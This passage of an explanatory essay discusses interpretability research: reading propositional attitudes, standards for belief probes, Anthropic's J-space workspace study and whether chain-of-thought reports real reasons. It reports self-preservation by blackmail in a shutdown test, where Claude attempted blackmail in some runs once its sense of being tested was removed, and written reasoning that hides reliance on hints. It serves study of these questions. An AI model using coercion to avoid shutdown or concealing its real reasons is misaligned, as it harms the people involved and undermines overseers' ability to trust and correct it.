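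Another gap in the third step of Huh and colleagues' argument is that a learner with many tasks may well need many distinctions, but need not give them all the same weight. A fisherman and a skater live in the same world, and both can tell thick ice from thin and smooth from rough. Asked to pick the odd one out of three sheets of ice, they might still choose differently, because the fisherman cares most about thickness and the skater about smoothness. Similarly, people sorted objects by redness where GPT-3.5 sorted them by use. We don't conclude from the way the fisherman and the skater sort ice that they have different concepts of it, as long as each can follow what the other says about it.

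## What a model's inner states and written reasoning show

A model can arrange its concepts much as people do without sharing any particular thought with them. In the same way, a fisherman and a skater may sort sheets of ice identically and still disagree about whether a given sheet will hold. To tell from a model's activations whether it has the thought that the ice is too thin, researchers have to learn more than which concepts are active.

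### From topics to attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to read a model's propositional attitudes. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Someone who knew which still wouldn't know whether the model had it as a goal, expected it to happen or was only supposing it for the sake of argument. A model helping to write a thriller and a model warning a walker might both represent that the ice will break.

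Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a "thought logging" system that turns a model's activations into a running list of its attitudes. One entry might record that a chess-playing model judges, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. A complete list is probably impossible, because each belief disposes its holder to endlessly many others. Anyone who believes that the ice is thin, for example, is also disposed to believe that the ice is thin or the moon is cheese. The log would have to be limited to attitudes that are active or important.

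Theories of content suggest that evidence about what a state represents can come from what it carries information about and from how the system uses it. An experiment with the board game Othello provided both kinds of evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, then trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict what was on each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on square e4 became a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. The network seems to have represented the proposition that there was a black piece on e4.

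The method worked because the researchers could list every proposition in advance and check it against the board. Ordinary conversation has no such list, and it also raises the problem of how concepts combine. If the concepts Greg, Maria, Italy and Spain are all active, Greg may live in Italy and Maria in Spain, or the other way round. Jiahai Feng and colleagues found that a model marks which name goes with which country in a special part of its activations, and they used this to read off facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers calls the result suggestive but far from an open-ended log.

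Researchers have also tried to change a model's beliefs. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a text began with the statement that Rome has a tower, the edited model didn't continue it by naming the Eiffel Tower. A person who thought the tower was in Rome would probably do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

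Another method, the sparse autoencoder, describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, and doesn't require researchers to choose the concepts first. Anthropic used it in 2024 to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for sycophancy. Chalmers points out that the sycophancy feature may be active because the model is flattering someone, which it could do without any concept of flattery.

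If externalism is right, none of these methods can identify all of a model's content, because its counterpart on Twin Earth could have exactly the same activations but different content. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the model's surroundings, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

### When an inner state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a state inside a model a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

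- Accuracy: where the model ought to know the answer, the state mostly marks true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: the marks respect logic, and they don't change when someone rephrases a statement without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model's output depends on the state in the way that it would depend on a belief.

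Accuracy, which resembles Davidson's principle of charity, is not enough by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes could tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Better-chosen sentences would help, but for well-settled facts, the true statements are nearly always also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe.

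Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent thinker's probabilities for even and odd add up to 100%. However, coherence doesn't show that a state tracks what is true in the real world, because a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The difference in activations between true and false statements about cities wasn't the same for positive statements as for negative ones. This matters more to whether anyone can read a model's beliefs than to whether it has them. The fisherman's brain might store what he knows about faces and numbers in quite different ways, and he would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and they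 value uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions nobody can answer yet.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because true beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to deceive or to inform, but its outputs would be very different in each case. Researchers can still change an inner state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if a belief had changed.

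### A workspace of unspoken words

Anthropic ran the most extensive experiments of this kind, inspired by global workspace theory, an account of human thought that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which mostly work in parallel and independently. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. We can talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it, while the rest of the brain's work goes on without our noticing. Dehaene and Naccache equate being in the workspace with being conscious, but researchers can test their claims about reporting and reasoning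 without settling whether they are right about consciousness.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in several Claude models, chiefly Sonnet 4.5. They began by searching for states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. The table of averages, J, gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

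token scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, and U is the model's last step, which converts the final layer into a score for each token. The formula omits a rescaling step. Suppose a small increase in one unit raises the later score for "spider" by three times that increase in one text and by an amount equal to it in another. The average effect is 2, so if the unit's activation is 5, it contributes 10 to the score for "spider". Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps a general readiness to produce the word.

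Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects. The states it picks out, which usually combine no more than about 25 word patterns, make up the J-space. The researchers tested whether the J-space had five properties of the human workspace: whether the model can report its contents, bring things into it on request, reason with it, use one item in it for many purposes, and do routine work without it.

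For the first, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". The lens selects states by their effect on words, which makes this result less surprising. A better test used concept patterns found without the lens, by recording the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a concept. Only 6–7% of the variation in these patterns lay in the J-space. Swapping that small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%.

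To test Claude's control over its inner states, researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence correctly while the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When Claude was told to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it, much as people have trouble when they try not to think of a white bear.

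The clearest example of reasoning comes from the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", to which Claude answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern and changed nothing else, Claude answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the middle step produced the answer that matched the new step in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

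The model seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number of legs, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" pattern already contained a trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

This is good evidence that the model steps from one represented thing to another, but those who suspect that models only associate could accept it, since webs bring spiders to mind and spiders bring eight legs to mind. The test of flexible use is harder for them to explain. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in several prompts, replacing the pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China", and Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. If the pattern merely triggered whatever Claude associates most strongly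 with China, Claude should have given the same answer to every question. The model appears to apply whichever operation the question calls for to whatever the pattern stands for, somewhat as a rule applies to whatever fills its variable. But it does so unevenly: across 16 such operations, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

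To test routine work, researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its inner states. When asked what language a passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This seems similar to how a person can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

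### What the model lost without it

Gurnee and colleagues then disabled the whole J-space by removing the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a range of layers, except for words the model was about to output. Under the strongest version of this intervention, Claude could answer almost no two-step questions like the one about the spider. Its scores for summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. It did about as well as before at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, telling praise from complaint, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions.

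On school mathematics problems, Claude coped much better with the loss of inner states when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written steps seem to have partly made up for the missing states.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the lost ones as flexible, but the boundary isn't quite where one would expect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't need the J-space. Yet Claude did much worse on open trivia questions, though it did well when choosing among given answers. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition.

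### How closely this resembles a human workspace

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who call the study a landmark. They also list many differences between the J-space and the human workspace. The table combines their comparison with the figures from the study:

| | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Report | They can put the contents into words | It can too, but the lens was built to find such states |
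| Flexible use | Many brain systems draw on the same content | Many later computations draw on the same pattern |
| Routine work | Goes on outside the workspace | Goes on outside the J-space |
| Broadcasting | Neurons with long fibres spread the contents | Later layers amplify word patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones |
| Capacity | Three or four items | About 25 word patterns, but only around six unrelated words |
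| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Sudden in one experiment |
| Keeping a thought going | Loops between brain areas sustain it | One pass through the layers for each token |
| The recent past | Fades within seconds | All earlier tokens in the conversation stay available |

The experiment on entry fed Claude a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test because a human brain shown a barely visible image also settles into one of two states.

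The lack of loops is a larger difference. A person can think silently about something for minutes, but a model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and to continue beyond that it has to output a token and read it back. Dehaene and Naccache think that the network's depth and repeated output may partly make up for this. They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, which matters more to whether it is the same kind of subject as we are than to whether it can reason about spiders.

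In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules and broadcasts information to all of them. Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that nobody has shown that Claude has such modules. It may consist of many overlapping circuits, which would make it less clear what a workspace would connect.

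The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026), he argues mainly against using the J-space to track consciousness. But according to the newsletter AXR Lab, he also disputes the structure that Gurnee and colleagues describe, with early "sensory" layers, a middle workspace and final "motor" layers that prepare the next word. He reports that running Anthropic's published code on open models, whose weights anyone can download, shows no clear division into three. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model for Anthropic's collection of commentaries, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

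Hoel and Nanda could both be right. The spider swap needs a state that represents the middle step and that later layers use, and a model could have such a state without dividing neatly into three regions. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the boundary with the final layers after looking at the data, and that the early layers may seem empty only because of a flaw in the lens. Hoel's objection therefore barely weakens the claim that Claude reasons through unspoken steps, but it is a serious problem for the suggestion that language models in general have the layout of a human workspace.

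### Finding only what has a name

The Jacobian lens has one pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary, so its output is always words or pieces of words. If a model were using a distinction that no word expresses, the lens would return the nearest words or a meaningless list. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these come from noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something they have failed to recognise. The proposed search for states that no human concept describes would have to begin with cases like these.

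Truth probes have the same bias, since they start from a human concept. A sparse autoencoder finds features without starting from one, but somebody then has to label them. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude did much of the labelling. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature was sometimes active for other bridges, so its label may have been too narrow. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, so reading it leaves most of what happens inside the model undescribed.

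Swapping states partly addresses this worry. If the state labeled "spider" represented something quite different, replacing it with the one labeled "ant" would be unlikely to make the model answer six, the number of legs on an ant. This is good evidence that some of the model's states work like human concepts, but there is no comparable evidence about how many do.

A list of words also falls short of a thought in Chalmers's sense. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that discovered an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. As Claude read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model considering coercion. It may have been, but anyone following the plot of a thriller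 would have the same words in mind, even if they would never consider blackmail themselves.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

A model that writes out a chain of thought before answering produces whole sentences, which often include attitudes, as in "I suspect that the ice is thin, so I should warn him." Chalmers observes that this would be close to an ideal thought log if it were accurate, but that it often isn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when explaining its answer afterwards. Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to be accurate, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

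Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. They also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

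The written reasoning may still have contributed to the models' answers in these cases. A model might work through a problem and then use the hint to choose between two closely matched answers. But someone reading the reasoning would usually not have known that the hint played any part.

In one experiment in the 2026 workspace study, Claude usually argued for a choice it hadn't made. Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes Claude preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option Claude had rejected, and let it continue. Claude argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they instead started the reply with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong statement of someone else's preference, Claude argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. The lens often showed "BUT" just after the unwanted choice, though Claude's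 text contained no objection.

In the test with the executive's affair, however, Claude's written reasoning included a suspicion that affected what it did. Claude wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Even without the suspicion, it declined to blackmail anyone in most runs.

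People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Dehaene and Naccache cite a later experiment that resembles the one with Claude's preferences. People chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down.

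Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. Outsiders' guesses did tend to match the explanations people gave. A model trained on human explanations could easily learn to explain its choices the same way.

The shoppers still differ from the models with hints in an important way, because they had no reason to suspect that position mattered. The professor's opinion was in the text the model was reading, and a careful person who relied on it could have mentioned it. The shoppers also explained their choices after making them, whereas the models wrote their reasoning before answering. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who think aloud as they solve a problem with a hint beside it. Dehaene and Naccache say that human introspection is real but largely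 limited to slow, step-by-step thinking of that kind.

The shoppers could reason even though they misreported their reasons, so a model's misreports don't show that it can't reason. The misreports do show that a person's or a model's explanation isn't enough to establish how they reached a conclusion. With a model, researchers can at least replace "spider" with "ant" and see whether the answer changes.
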